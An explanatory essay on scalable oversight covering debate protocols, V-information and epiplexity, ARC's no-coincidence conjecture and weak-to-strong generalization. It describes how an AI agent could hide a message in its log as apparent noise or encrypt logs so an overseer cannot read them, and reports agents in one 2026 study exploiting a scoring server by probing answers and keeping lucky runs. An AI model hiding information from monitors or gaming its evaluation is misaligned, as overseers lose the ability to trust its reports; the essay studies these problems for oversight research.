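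It is obvious how Bob should choose a paper for a majority vote, but other arguments may rely more on some claims than on others. In general, Bob gives each claim a weight. Call a set of claims critical if changing the answers to all of them would change the conclusion. Bob chooses the weights so that every critical set has a total weight of at least 1 and the total over all the claims is as small as possible. That smallest total is the fractional block sensitivity, ρ. He then picks a claim with probability proportional to its weight. If Alice's conclusion is false, the claims she lied about form a critical set, so Bob picks one of them with probability at least 1/ρ.

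In the example with 66 papers, every critical set includes at least 17 of them. Bob gives each paper a weight of 1/17, for a total of 66/17, or just under 4. With 50 papers, each paper needs a weight of 1 and ρ is 50.

Judging whether a paper is sound may also be hard, so the debate continues. Alice splits the claim about the chosen paper into smaller claims, and Bob again picks one. Suppose this goes on for five levels, with 99 claims at each step and a ρ of at most 4. The full argument then breaks down into 99⁵ small questions, or about 9.5 billion. If Alice's original claim is false, a single run of the debate has at least a 1/4⁵, or 1 in 1,024, chance of reaching a lie. About 7,100 runs would give a 99.9% chance of catching her at least once, and a person would answer only one question per run.

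This version improves on the prover–estimator protocol because its guarantee covers each question and not just the average. It also makes honesty each debater's best strategy whatever the other does, which should make training easier. Chen and colleagues' robust computations, from the work on single provers, are a special case in which all the weights are equal. But Alice, unlike the prover in that work, can invent her argument as she goes. The parties only have to agree on a simple rule for combining the answers at each step, and a person has to be able to see that the rule gives the right conclusion if the answers are right.

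Alice still has to be able to answer every smaller question that might come up. If she knows from experience that her conclusion is right but can't say which of the smaller claims are true, she can't defend it.

### Why the number of questions cannot fall much further

Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol of this kind can do much better. To see why, suppose a checker asks about only one of the 66 papers. However it chooses, there is a set of 17 papers from which it has at most a 17/66 chance of picking. If those 17 are the false ones, Alice's claim is false, but the checker will usually find nothing wrong.

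The same reasoning extends to several levels. If every step of the argument has a sensitivity of at least ρ, a checker that asks m questions can tell a true claim from some false one with an advantage of at most m/ρᵈ, where d is the number of levels. If ρ is 4 and there are five levels, a checker that is right at least 90% of the time, whether the claim is true or false, must ask at least 820 questions. This holds even if the checker can see Alice's entire argument.

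The limit applies to the total number of questions that Bob and the judge ask, including those that Bob answers by predicting what a person would say. The limit is therefore compatible with doubly-efficient debate, where a person may answer only one question, because Bob would have to work through all 9.5 billion steps himself to find out which step to ask about.

The proof assumes that human judgement is a black box, meaning that the only way to find out what a person thinks about a question is to ask. It also assumes that all the small questions are different, since a checker could otherwise settle many of them at once. The sum-check protocol avoids such limits because its verifier can inspect the formula itself. Doing the same with human judgement would more or less require reading the code that implements it, which Li and colleagues think is implausible. They leave open whether some weaker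 assumption about human judgement might help.

For now, a debater with limited computing power who can't locate the flaw in an argument has to rely on robust arguments. The claim that a program has no back door is not robust, because one bad line can make it false. If a debater is good at finding back doors, he can point to the bad line and the judge can look at it. If neither debater can find the back door, random checks are very unlikely to reveal it.

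### What the judge still has to get right

In a debate, the judge can skip most of the reading and doesn't have to find the answer or know how it could be found. The judge can even be unfamiliar with the concepts. Irving and colleagues imagine a debate about a proof thousands of pages long, in a field the judge has never studied. The debaters narrow their disagreement to a single inference, and the judge may be able to see from its form that it is valid, without knowing what its terms mean.

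A debate has to end at something the judge can check. When two electricians disagree about a connector, the homeowner cannot tell who is right. But if they argue until one says that the connector is rated for 10 amps and the circuit carries 16, she can read the label on each and compare the numbers. This only works if she can see the labels. As Irving and colleagues point out, debating whether a coin landed heads is useless if nobody ever reveals the coin. Debate makes up for a judge's lack of skill or computing power, but it can't replace evidence that the judge has no trustworthy way to inspect.

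The judge also has to read the labels correctly. The theorems about recursive debate define the human answer to a question at the bottom as correct, so they do not cover human error. Even rare mistakes could matter. In the debate with five levels, a dishonest Alice might be caught in only about seven of the 7,100 runs. If the judge wrongly rejects one true claim in a thousand, an honest Alice will also lose about seven runs, so her results will look the same as a dishonest Alice's.

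Asking several people each question would remove most random errors, but not mistakes that nearly everyone makes. People tend to judge an argument by whether they already believe its conclusion, and a dishonest debater has an incentive to steer towards questions where that tendency helps its case. Protocols that treat human answers as random allow for disagreement between people, but it is still unknown whether any protocol can tolerate a judge who is consistently wrong about some questions. Irving and colleagues infer from their theorem that there is some level of judging ability above which the debaters' abilities are the main limit. Only experiments can show whether people reach that level, and on which questions.

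## Information that is present but too costly to extract

An obfuscated argument contains a flaw that neither the judge nor the other debater can find with a feasible amount of work. Encryption relies on a similar effect. One of its basic tools is the pseudorandom generator, a program that stretches a short random string, the seed, into a much longer string that looks random.

Suppose a generator turns a 256-bit seed into a million bits. It has 2²⁵⁶ possible seeds, so its output has at most 256 bits of entropy. An observer with unlimited computation could run the generator on every seed and compare the results with the first 300 or so bits of the output. This would almost certainly identify the right seed, and therefore all the remaining bits. A real observer testing a billion billion seeds a second would need more than 10⁵¹ years to try them all.

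Trying every seed might not be the only way, so the definition of a pseudorandom generator rules out every efficient shortcut. For any polynomial-time test D, the difference

|Pr[D(G(s)) = 1] − Pr[D(u) = 1]|

has to shrink faster than 1/kᶜ for every constant c as the seed length k grows. Here G(s) is the generator's output on a random seed and u is a string of coin tosses of the same length. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, give an equivalent condition: no efficient observer can predict the next bit from the earlier ones noticeably better than by guessing. After reading 999,999 bits, you would still have only about an even chance of getting the last one right.

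The seed is a certificate that the string came from the generator, because anyone who has it can run the generator and compare the output. No known certificate for the opposite claim, that no seed produces a given string, is always short. Suppose an AI agent fills part of its log with random-looking characters and describes them as noise. The overseer will know that the description was false if somebody gives her a key that turns the characters into a readable message, but without such a key she can't confirm that it was true.

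Nobody has proved that pseudorandom generators exist. They exist only if there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. If P equalled NP, neither would exist, since an efficient algorithm could find a generator's seed. Hardness assumptions sometimes fail, as the exponential-time hypothesis did in October 2026, but such a failure may not help any real observer. Voss (2026), in *AI Models Independently Refute 27-Year-Old ETH Conjecture*, reports that Anthropic's models refuted the hypothesis independently of OpenAI's. Anthropic's algorithm for 3-SAT beats brute force only on problems with more than 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ variables, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

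### V-information

Shannon's theory measures available information, because it assumes an observer with unlimited computation. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, introduced a measure of extractable information. They start from a set V of prediction rules, which are the ones a particular observer is able to use. A rule f looks at the evidence x and gives a probability f[x](y) to each possible answer y. It can also make a forecast without evidence, written f[∅](y). The observer's uncertainty about the answer Y, given the evidence X, is the average surprise under the best rule in the set:

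H_V(Y | X) = the minimum, over all f in V, of the average of −log₂ f[x](y).

V-information is the amount by which the evidence reduces that uncertainty:

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y | ∅) − H_V(Y | X).

For example, let Y be whether an agent copied a customer database to an outside server, with yes and no equally likely, and let X be the agent's log. Without the log, the overseer's best forecast is 50%, so she has one bit of uncertainty. If the log is in plain text and always lets her work out the answer, it has one bit of V-information for her. If it lets her reach only 90% confidence, and she is right nine times in ten, it has about 0.53 bits. If the agent encrypted the log and she can't decrypt it, her forecast stays at 50% and the log has no V-information for her. The encrypted log still has one bit of Shannon information, because V-information equals Shannon information when V includes every possible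 rule.

Applying a procedure t to X cannot increase the Shannon information it contains about Y, because anyone who could learn something from t(X) could also start with X and apply t first. But this assumes that the observer can carry out t. The overseer has no rule that decrypts the log and then reads it, so if a computer decrypts it for her, the log's V-information rises from zero to one bit.

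V-information also depends on the direction of inference. For an ordinary computer, two large primes have full V-information about their product, but the product has almost none about the primes.

An observer can miss information that is present and unencrypted. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) notes that if a network represents something in a highly nonlinear form, the total information can be high and the usable information low. Suppose two neurons are each on or off at random, and the model gives a false answer whenever exactly one of them is on. A monitor that can only add up weighted neuron values gets no information from the pair, because false answers are equally common whether a given neuron is on or off. Adding a third value that records whether the two neurons differ gives the monitor the full bit of information.

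V-information is an average, and it can never be negative because the best rule can always ignore the evidence. In a single case, though, evidence can make the overseer's estimate less accurate. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) describes a single-case version that compares the probability of the true answer with and without the evidence. Suppose the agent did copy the database, but its log looks so innocent that the probability the overseer assigns to copying drops from 50% to 10%. The log then gave her log₂(0.1/0.5), or about −2.3 bits.

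Xu and colleagues also proved that researchers can estimate V-information from examples. For many sets of rules, quadrupling the number of examples roughly halves the error. However, the examples need known answers, which an overseer lacks for questions that only the overseen system can answer. An estimate could also go out of date if the system started writing its logs differently.

### Time-bounded entropy and epiplexity

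As Finzi and colleagues point out, V-information limits how long a rule takes to use but not how long it takes to find. If every agent encrypts its log with the same key, a decryption program with that key written into it is a fast rule. A set V of all fast rules includes this program, so the logs count as fully readable even if nobody can find the key.

Their own measures count the length of the program as well as its running time. Suppose you want to send a data set to a colleague in as few bits as possible. You first send a program that predicts the data, then whatever your colleague needs to correct the predictions. A longer program may need fewer corrections. Finzi and colleagues take the program P* that minimizes the total,

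|P| + the average of log₂ 1/P(X),

among programs that run within T steps, where |P| is the program's length in bits and P(X) is the probability it gives to the data. They call the length of P* the epiplexity of the data, which measures the structure that an observer with time T can find. The second term, for P*, is the time-bounded entropy, which measures what still looks random to that observer.

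| Source of a million bits | Shannon entropy | Time-bounded entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 0101… or 1010…, equally likely | 1 bit | a few bits at most |
| Fair coin tosses | 1,000,000 bits | about 1,000,000 bits |
| Generator with a 256-bit seed | at most 256 bits | about 1,000,000 bits |

All three sources have low epiplexity because a very short program is the best model of each. For the pseudorandom generator, Finzi and colleagues prove that an n-bit output has time-bounded entropy greater than n − 2 − nε for polynomial-time observers, where ε is the most that an efficient test can gain over guessing. A program that predicted the output any better would distinguish it from coin tosses, which the definition of a pseudorandom generator rules out.

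In one experiment, language models were given a random row of 64 cells, each either 0 or 1, and trained to predict the row after 48 steps of a simple process. At each step, a fixed rule sets each cell's new value from its old value and those of its two neighbours. The data set contained 100 million tokens. The starting row determines the final row, so an observer with unlimited computing power would have no uncertainty about the result.

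The results depended on the rule. With rule 15, which produces simple repeating patterns, the models soon made nearly perfect predictions. With rule 54, which produces a mixture of order and disorder, they kept improving slowly during training and learned a lot of structure. With rule 30, they made no progress and predicted the final row no better than chance.

However, a program given rule 30 can compute the final row in 64 × 48 = 3,072 small updates. The language models had to give the final row directly, without writing out the rows in between. In another test, with rule 54, Finzi and colleagues compared models that predicted the final row directly with models that wrote out intermediate rows. The latter did worse on small compute budgets, but above a certain budget they suddenly did better. What looks random may therefore depend on whether the observer has enough compute to work step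 by step.

A further test measured how much compute a model needed to extract information. The researchers ran rule 30 for four steps on a row of 32 cells and hid the first h cells of the starting row. The model predicted the final row one cell at a time, so it could use the cells it had already seen to infer the hidden ones. Its total uncertainty eventually fell to h bits, which means that it worked out the hidden cells and predicted everything else correctly. But the compute this took grew exponentially with h, as it would if the model tried every possible combination of hidden cells, of which there are 1,024 for 10 cells and about a million for 20.

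Each of these measures gives an overseer only part of the information it needs. Epiplexity measures how much structure an observer can find, whether or not that structure is relevant to safety. V-information concerns a particular question, but it depends on which rules the observer is assumed to have.

### The no-coincidence conjecture

Knowing the seed makes a million random-looking bits predictable. For an overseer, it matters whether a stronger system could always supply a similarly short explanation that makes a hidden fact easy to check. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), an AI safety organization, has stated a version of this question as a precise conjecture.

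The Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* builds on the mathematician Timothy Gowers's proposal that any apparently outrageous coincidence in mathematics has a reason. For instance, if 11% of the digits of π turned out to be 3s, you would expect somebody to be able to explain why, even without a proof.

ARC's conjecture is about reversible circuits, in which every gate, and therefore the whole circuit, turns different inputs into different outputs. The circuit C takes 3n bits and returns 3n bits. It has the property P if no input that ends in n zeros gives an output that also ends in n zeros. According to the conjecture, there is a polynomial-time verifier that receives C and an advice string π, such that

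- for every circuit C that has the property P, there is a string π, of length polynomial in the size of C, that makes the verifier accept;
- for 99% of random reversible circuits, no such π exists.

ARC suggests building a random circuit from n² layers of n gates each, with random wiring. Each gate is equally likely to be any of the 40,320 reversible functions on three bits.

To see why P would be an outrageous coincidence, take n = 10. About a million inputs (2²⁰) end in ten zeros. If the circuit scrambles its inputs thoroughly, each of these has a 1 in 1,024 chance of giving an output that also ends in ten zeros, so you would expect about 1,024 such cases. The chance that there are none is about e⁻¹⁰²⁴, or 1 in 10⁴⁴⁵. In general, this chance is about e to the power −2ⁿ.

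Circuits with the property exist, and some have it for an obvious reason. For example, if a circuit flips every bit, an input that ends in zeros gives an output that ends in ones. The conjecture is that every circuit with the property has some structure that explains it, and that a short advice string can identify this structure for the verifier.

An overseer can't replace the explanation with random tests. For n = 100, testing a typical circuit on a random input that ends in 100 zeros has about a 1 in 10³⁰ chance of finding a violation, so a billion tests that find no violation are almost no evidence that a circuit has the property. ARC first considered circuits that output 1 on every input, but dropped that version partly because a verifier could check a few random inputs and would need no advice.

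### Why the verifier may make mistakes

If the 99% were 100%, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = co-NP, which most theorists doubt. For any logical formula, you can build a reversible circuit that leaves its last n bits unchanged if the values in its input satisfy the formula, and flips them if they don't. This circuit has the property P exactly when no values satisfy the formula. A verifier that never accepted a circuit without P would therefore give short certificates for all unsatisfiable formulas, and through them for every question in co-NP.

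With the 99% condition, an accepted explanation is strong evidence that a circuit has the property, but not proof. Consider circuits that leave the first n of their 3n bits unchanged and scramble the other 2n with no visible structure. Only 2ⁿ inputs to the scrambled part end in n zeros, and each has a 1 in 2ⁿ chance of giving an output that also ends in n zeros. In about 37% of these circuits, none of those inputs gives such an output, so the circuit has the property. The verifier has to accept all of these, but it presumably can't distinguish them from the other 63%, so it will accept many of those too.

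The 99% condition covers only randomly chosen circuits, which is a serious limitation for an overseer. Training shapes an AI system, and an adversary might design one to be among the 1% of circuits for which the verifier accepts false explanations.

### What a proof or a refutation would mean

If the conjecture is true and somebody finds the verifier, a weak overseer could ask a stronger system why a circuit never does a certain thing, and check the answer in polynomial time. But the conjecture doesn't limit how much work it takes to find the explanation, so the stronger system might be unable to provide one. Even if it could, a person might not understand it. ARC doesn't aim for explanations that people can follow, because it thinks it's unsafe to assume that people can understand the parts of a network that matter for safety.

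ARC also thinks the conjecture, if true, probably cannot be proved or refuted from the standard axioms of mathematics. A proof would have to rule out the possibility that some circuit has the property by chance, however unlikely. Researchers might instead find a particular verifier that seems to work and rely on it without proof.

If the conjecture is false, every verifier that passes the 99% test misses at least one circuit with the property. The circuit itself determines whether it has the property, but no short explanation would convince that verifier. An interactive proof could still establish the property, since the question lies in PSPACE, though the prover might need exponential time. ARC writes that if the conjecture were refuted, it might lose faith that neural networks are explainable in its sense and change its research direction.

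Dunbar and Aaronson (2025) write in *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* that a refutation of the conjecture would be evidence that inscrutable circuits can be common and that we should expect them inside AI models. But a refutation might show only that each verifier misses some circuit, and such circuits could be extremely rare. Eric Neyman, a researcher at ARC, notes that a refutation might not identify a particular circuit.

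Whether or not the conjecture is true, standard cryptographic assumptions imply that some neural networks have properties that no efficient examiner can detect. This is compatible with the conjecture, which requires only that an explanation exists, not that the examiner can find it.

### What researchers have learned since

ARC formulated the conjecture in 2023 and published it in 2025, and nobody has proved or refuted it. *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* shows that a refutation would prove that NP and co-NP differ. That would imply that P and NP differ, so refuting the conjecture is at least as hard as solving one of the most famous open problems in mathematics.

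The same post shows that the 99% figure may matter less than it seems. Under an extra assumption about how one problem can be translated into another, the conjecture implies a stronger version in which the failure rate among circuits that lack the property can be made arbitrarily small. However, the verifier's running time might grow exponentially as that rate shrinks. The post's author leans towards thinking the conjecture is false.

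The argument that P is a coincidence also depends on random circuits behaving like random scramblings. Jacob Hilton, also of ARC, thinks it very likely that only a tiny fraction of random circuits have the property. He wrote that ARC would have to abandon the conjecture if this turned out to be wrong. Neyman reports that in experiments with small reversible circuits, the circuits with the property had very obvious structure that explained it. This is only mild evidence for the conjecture, because structure is easiest to see in small circuits.

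Dunbar and Aaronson took a first step towards a version for neural networks. They found that for a wide network with random weights to give nearly independent outputs for different inputs, as a random scrambling would, its activation function (the function each neuron applies to its input) must be nonlinear and average zero over normally distributed inputs. The common activation function ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, meets these conditions only if about 0.4 is subtracted from its output. Otherwise, a deep network's outputs for different inputs become increasingly alike, so similar behaviour on many inputs would be unsurprising. For networks that meet the conditions, Dunbar and Aaronson propose a new rare property: that no input in a given set makes all the outputs negative.

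The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* describes the center's shift in 2025 to a more concrete goal, outperforming random sampling as a way to understand what a network will output. *Low probability estimation*, a talk on the website of the research organization FAR.AI, describes the conjecture behind this work. Under this "matching sampling principle", if random sampling can estimate a quantity, a method that exploits the network's internal structure can estimate it at least as well.

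An overseer can't rely on random sampling to find rare failures. If a model does something catastrophic on one input in a trillion, a billion random tests have a 99.9% chance of missing it. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, estimated a network's average output without running any inputs through it. They started with the statistical distribution of the inputs and used the weights to calculate approximately how each layer changes it.

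For a network of fixed depth with n neurons in each layer, they proved that their best method can match the accuracy of sampling in about 1/n of the time, provided the required accuracy is high enough. In experiments with four hidden layers of 256 neurons each, it sometimes beat sampling by a factor of more than 100. Its advantage also grew as the estimated events became rarer. But these networks were untrained, with random weights, and their inputs came from a simple known distribution. To use such a method on a trained language model, an overseer would also need a formal description of the inputs the model will receive and of what counts as a catastrophe.

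## Training a strong model on a weak model's labels

Suppose a student halfway through an Italian course marks 1,000 Italian sentences as correct or incorrect and gets 700 right. She shows the list to a native speaker without explaining the marks, and asks him to mark 1,000 more the same way. He may guess that the marks are about grammar and get nearly all the new ones right. Or he may notice that she tends to reject long sentences, and reject them too.

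An overseer can train a stronger AI model on imperfect answers that the overseer supplies, hoping that the model learns the intended task. If the trained model is more accurate than the overseer, researchers call this weak-to-strong generalization. It happens in many experiments, but the overseer doesn't verify the model's answers. Researchers know that the model improved because they have the correct answers, which an overseer of a superhuman system would not have.

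### The original experiment

At OpenAI, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, used small models as stand-ins for human overseers. For each task, they trained three models:

1. The teacher is a small model that they fine-tuned (trained further) on correct answers. It then labelled new examples, making mistakes.
2. The student is a larger model that they fine-tuned on the teacher's labels, mistakes included.
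3. The ceiling is a copy of the larger model that they fine-tuned on correct answers, to see how well it could do.

All the models belonged to the GPT-4 family. Pre-training the largest took about ten million times as much compute as pre-training the smallest. Pre-training is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text.

Their measure of success is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

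PGR = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher).

If the teacher gets 60% of the test questions right, the student 75% and the ceiling model 85%, the PGR is (75 − 60)/(85 − 60) = 0.6. A PGR of 0 means the student is no better than its teacher, and a PGR of 1 means it matches the ceiling. In this example, even a student with a PGR of 1 would get 15% of the questions wrong.

The experiments used three kinds of task. The language tasks were yes-or-no questions from 22 datasets, on subjects such as ethics, science and common sense. In the chess task, the model had to find the best first move in a puzzle. In reward modelling, it had to predict which of two chatbot replies a person would prefer. Developers use such predictions to train chatbots, so this task is the closest of the three to real oversight, and it had the worst results.

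| Task | Gap recovered with plain fine-tuning | What helped most |
|---|---|---|
| Language questions | More than 20% with very weak teachers, often more than 50% for the largest students | A confidence loss, which raised the figure from about 25% to nearly 80% for the widest gap |
| Chess puzzles | Close to zero with the weakest teachers, more than 40% for some small gaps | Going through models of intermediate size |
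| Reward modelling | About 10%, almost never more than 20% | Extra training on chat text, which added about 10 to 20 percentage points |

The confidence loss gives more weight to the student's own opinion. Plain fine-tuning pushes the student's answer towards the teacher's. The confidence loss pushes it towards a mixture:

target = (1 − α) × the teacher's probability + α × the student's own answer, rounded to 0 or 1.

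For the largest students, α, the weight on the student's own rounded prediction, rises from 0 to 0.75 over the first fifth of training. Suppose the teacher assigns a statement an 80% probability of being true, while the student assigns it 30%, which rounds to 0. Once α is 0.75, the target is 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × 0 = 0.2, so training pushes the student's estimate down from 30% toward 20%, further from the teacher's. This helps if the student is usually right when the two disagree. When the student was only slightly larger than the teacher, the method did a little worse than plain fine-tuning.

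In chess, Burns and colleagues used the teacher to train a slightly larger model, which then labelled puzzles for a larger one, and so on. This worked because students recovered much more of a small gap than of a large one. The same approach helped only slightly with the language questions and not at all with reward modelling.

### How a student can beat its teacher

Suppose a teacher's labels are right 70% of the time and the mistakes are random. The student can't predict which labels are wrong, so its best guess at any label is the correct answer. With enough examples, it can learn to answer almost every question correctly. But if the teacher is wrong about every question longer than 100 words, the student can best predict the labels by making the same mistakes.

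Burns and colleagues corrupted correct labels in several ways, always with the same error rate, and trained a student model on them. When they flipped labels at random, the student usually kept improving throughout training. When they flipped the labels of the longest questions, the student quickly learned the errors. Question length now predicted the labels but had nothing to do with the right answer, which is called a spurious correlation.

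In a more extreme test, they added the teacher's answer to the text of every question, so the student could copy the teacher just by repeating it. The average PGR fell from about 0.2 to 0.002 with plain fine-tuning, and from about 0.8 to 0.05 with the confidence loss.

In the ordinary experiments, larger students copied fewer of their teachers' mistakes than smaller students did, even though they had more capacity to copy them. This is probably because a large pre-trained model already represents the difference between true and false answers, and learning to use that representation is easier than learning to imitate a small model's errors.

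Fine-tuning on weak labels can also make this knowledge easier to extract. In one test, a simple program that only added up weighted neuron values read answers out of the large model with 72% accuracy. After the researchers fine-tuned the model on weak labels, a program of the same kind reached 78%. Fine-tuning the whole model on correct answers gave 82%. However, both programs had learned from correct answers.

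More training on weak labels can make the student worse. With unlimited labels, a student trained to match them would eventually copy its teacher perfectly, with a PGR of zero. On the language questions, stopping at the best moment would have raised the PGR by about 15 percentage points compared with training to the end, but identifying that moment required the correct answers. Stopping when the student agreed most with the teacher's labels achieved only about a third of that improvement.

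### Disagreement between student and teacher

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proved that under certain conditions the student improves by at least as much as it disagrees with its teacher. They consider tasks where the answer is a number, and measure error as the average squared difference from the correct answer. The misfit is the average squared difference between the student's answers and the teacher's. The theorem is

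student's error ≤ teacher's error − misfit.

This follows from geometry if each possible way of answering the questions is treated as a point in space. The points that the student can reach form a flat sheet. The correct answers are on the sheet, and the teacher's answers are above it. Training moves the student to the point on the sheet closest to the teacher's answers, which is directly below them. The student's answers, the teacher's answers and the correct answers then form a right-angled triangle. If the teacher's answers are 5 units from the correct answers and 4 units above the sheet, the student's answers are 3 units from the correct answers, by Pythagoras' theorem. In squared units, the teacher's error is 25, the misfit between student and teacher is 16, and the student's error is 9.

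The sheet has to be convex, meaning that a straight line between any two of its points stays inside it, but it doesn't have to be flat. It is convex if fine-tuning changes only the last layer of a network. *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (2025) extends the result to classification, where the answer is a category.

In experiments on artificial data and on predicting the properties of molecules, the gain was almost exactly equal to the misfit. An overseer can measure misfit without knowing any correct answers, so she could use it to estimate the gain, but only if the student can represent the correct answers at least approximately, as the theorem requires. When Charikar and colleagues swapped the two models, so that the better one taught the worse one, the misfit matched the student's loss of accuracy instead of its gain. They found the same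 pattern when a large network had too little pre-training data and ended up with worse representations than a small one. An overseer therefore has to know which model is better before she can tell whether a large misfit is a good sign.

### How large the gain can be

A student can beat its teacher even without any pre-training. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Even in Random Feature Networks, Provably* (Medvedev, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) shows this for simple networks with a random first layer, where training changes only the output layer. The student's only advantage is having more neurons, and its training has to stop early.

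Early stopping works because the student learns some patterns faster than others. If it learns a pattern at rate ψ, after training for time t it has learned a share 1 − e^(−ψt) of that pattern in the teacher's labels. Suppose the correct pattern has a rate of 1 and the teacher's mistakes have a rate of 0.01. At t = 5, the student has learned more than 99% of the correct pattern and about 5% of the mistakes. At t = 1,000, it has learned nearly all of both.

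Medvedev and colleagues also proved a limit on how much the student can improve on the teacher. On a scale where always answering zero gives an error of 1, the student's error cannot fall much below the square of the teacher's. A teacher with an error of 0.1 can at best produce a student with an error of about 0.01. If the teacher's error is 0.99, the student's can fall only to about 0.98, which is still barely better than always answering zero.

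In *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, Oliveira and Paquette (2026) found that a student can reach this limit when the target is a single simple pattern. Their proof relies on an approximation that they have not fully justified, though it fits their simulations closely. If the target combines several patterns, each may need a different stopping time, and the gain can be smaller. If the teacher has too few neurons to represent the target at all, the student has a large error too.

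This limit does not apply to every kind of learning. Wu and Sahai studied a classification problem in which the teacher's labels are almost random and the student has a better representation of the data than the teacher. Depending on the conditions, the student either learns the task or ends up guessing.

The number of weak labels matters too. Zeinalpour and Najafi (2026), in *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proved that a student can beat a teacher of the same capacity, even when both are fully trained, as long as the student sees an intermediate number of labels. With too few, the student doesn't learn enough about the task, and with too many, it also learns the teacher's mistakes. They cite an earlier large study of language models, which found that students similarly got worse when trained on too many of a teacher's labels. *The Capabilities and Limitations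 of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) also concludes that the student should not be trained too much on weak labels, and adds that the teacher needs to be well calibrated, meaning its confidence matches how often it is right.

### What pre-training contributes

For harder tasks, the student may need a head start from pre-training. *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) models learning as a search for the right direction in a space with many dimensions. In 10,000 dimensions, a random direction is typically within about a degree of perpendicular to the correct one. In this model, a student that starts from a random direction makes no real progress in the time available, even with correct labels.

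Pre-training can bring the student close enough to the correct direction for training on weak labels to move it closer, until the teacher's bias stops the improvement. The proof guarantees this only if the student starts within about 0.6 to 6 degrees of the correct direction, depending on the type of neuron, but in simulations it sometimes worked from as far as 50 degrees away. Yao and colleagues also tested hundreds of snapshots from the pre-training of two families of language models, Pythia and OLMo. Students from early snapshots failed to beat their teachers, but the ability to do so appeared fairly suddenly as pre-training went on.

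Awano and Suzuki (2026), in *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, analysed a student whose pre-training has already narrowed down where the target feature lies. If the inputs have 10,000 dimensions and pre-training has narrowed the feature to 100 of them, the student can find it with on the order of 100^1.5 = 1,000 weakly labelled examples, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors. The student also keeps the other features it learned in pre-training, whereas a standard form of fine-tuning can damage those that resemble the target.

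In this account, the weak labels help the student work out which part of the knowledge it already has is needed for the task, as the Italian learner's marks do for the native speaker. But the teacher's errors limit how precisely the student can find the right feature, and a teacher with a poor grasp of the task may point the student to the wrong one.

### Recovering 97% of the gap

In 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave the problem to nine AI agents running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 (*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*). The teacher model had half a billion parameters and the student had 4 billion. The main task was again to predict which of two chatbot replies people would prefer.

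Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four methods that Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* describes as among the most promising from prior research. They reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five more days, working a total of 800 hours at a cost of about $18,000.

One of their methods, with a PGR of 0.93, used consistency. If a student gives a 90% chance that reply A is better than reply B, it should give a 10% chance that B is better when the replies appear in the opposite order. The method adjusted the student to make its predictions both confident and consistent in this way, which requires no labels. It also gave more weight to training examples where the teacher's label agreed with a signal from inside the student.

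The agents never saw the correct answers directly. They sent their predictions to a server, which compared them with these answers and returned a PGR. They could submit predictions as often as they liked, and they found ways to exploit the setup. Some changed their answer to a single question and checked whether the score rose, which revealed the correct answer. Others trained many versions of a model and kept whichever happened to score best. On a coding task, they ran the programs to see whether they worked, bypassing both teacher and student.

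Wen and colleagues chose the chat task for the main result because it was harder to exploit, but the unlimited submissions probably still inflated the 0.97 somewhat. They also tried two of the agents' methods on other tasks. Both worked on mathematics, but only the best one worked on coding. When they applied a method with a PGR of 0.78 to Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system, accuracy rose by only half a percentage point, which could have been chance. They suspect this was because they didn't draw out the larger model's knowledge well enough, not because the method can't work at that scale.

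### Who holds the correct answers

Calculating a PGR requires correct answers, both to score the teacher, the student and the ceiling model and to train the ceiling model. Burns and colleagues checked their students against correct answers many times while developing their methods, although they held out their largest model and about half of the language tasks until the end. The agents' 800 hours of work depended on a server that held the correct answers.

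An overseer of a superhuman system would not have the correct answers to the questions that matter most. In an interactive proof, the verifier is likely to reject a false claim even if it could not have found the true answer itself. In weak-to-strong training, the teacher only supplies labels, and the procedure has no step for rejecting what the student learns if it is wrong.

*Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) shows with a small example that more unlabelled data cannot solve this problem. In the example, u, z and v are the results of three coin tosses, with +1 for heads and −1 for tails. The teacher's answer is 2u + z + v. The student cannot represent v, so it learns 2u + z.

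| Correct answer | Teacher's error | Student's error |
|---|---|---|
| u/2 + v | 3.25 | 4.25 |
| −u/2 − v | 11.25 | 8.25 |

Training made things worse in the first case and better in the second, but the coins, the teacher's answers and the student's answers are the same in both. So even an overseer with unlimited data and computing power cannot tell the two cases apart without some correct answers.

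An overseer may need correct answers to choose the best teacher, because the most accurate teacher is not always the best one. Li and Cai describe two situations in which the teachers have the same average error of 5, but the student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other. The student does better when it cannot represent the teachers' largest mistakes, because it then can't learn them.

The overseer may not need many correct answers. For the linear models that Li and Cai study, the number depends on how much the unlabelled data leave unresolved, not on the size of the student. But the answers have to be for the same kind of question that the student will face. An overseer can often get correct answers to easy questions, but it is uncertain how much those reveal about hard ones. When Burns and colleagues trained models on easy chess puzzles with correct answers, the models did not improve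 on the hardest puzzles. On the language tasks, however, large models trained only on easy examples often did well.

### Combining training with checking

Burns and colleagues describe their methods as proofs of concept and don't recommend using them in practice yet. One of their main concerns is that future models, which will probably be very good at predicting what people think, might learn to give the answer their human overseer would give, including any mistakes. The strong model copied its weak teacher in this way when the researchers wrote the teacher's opinion into every question.

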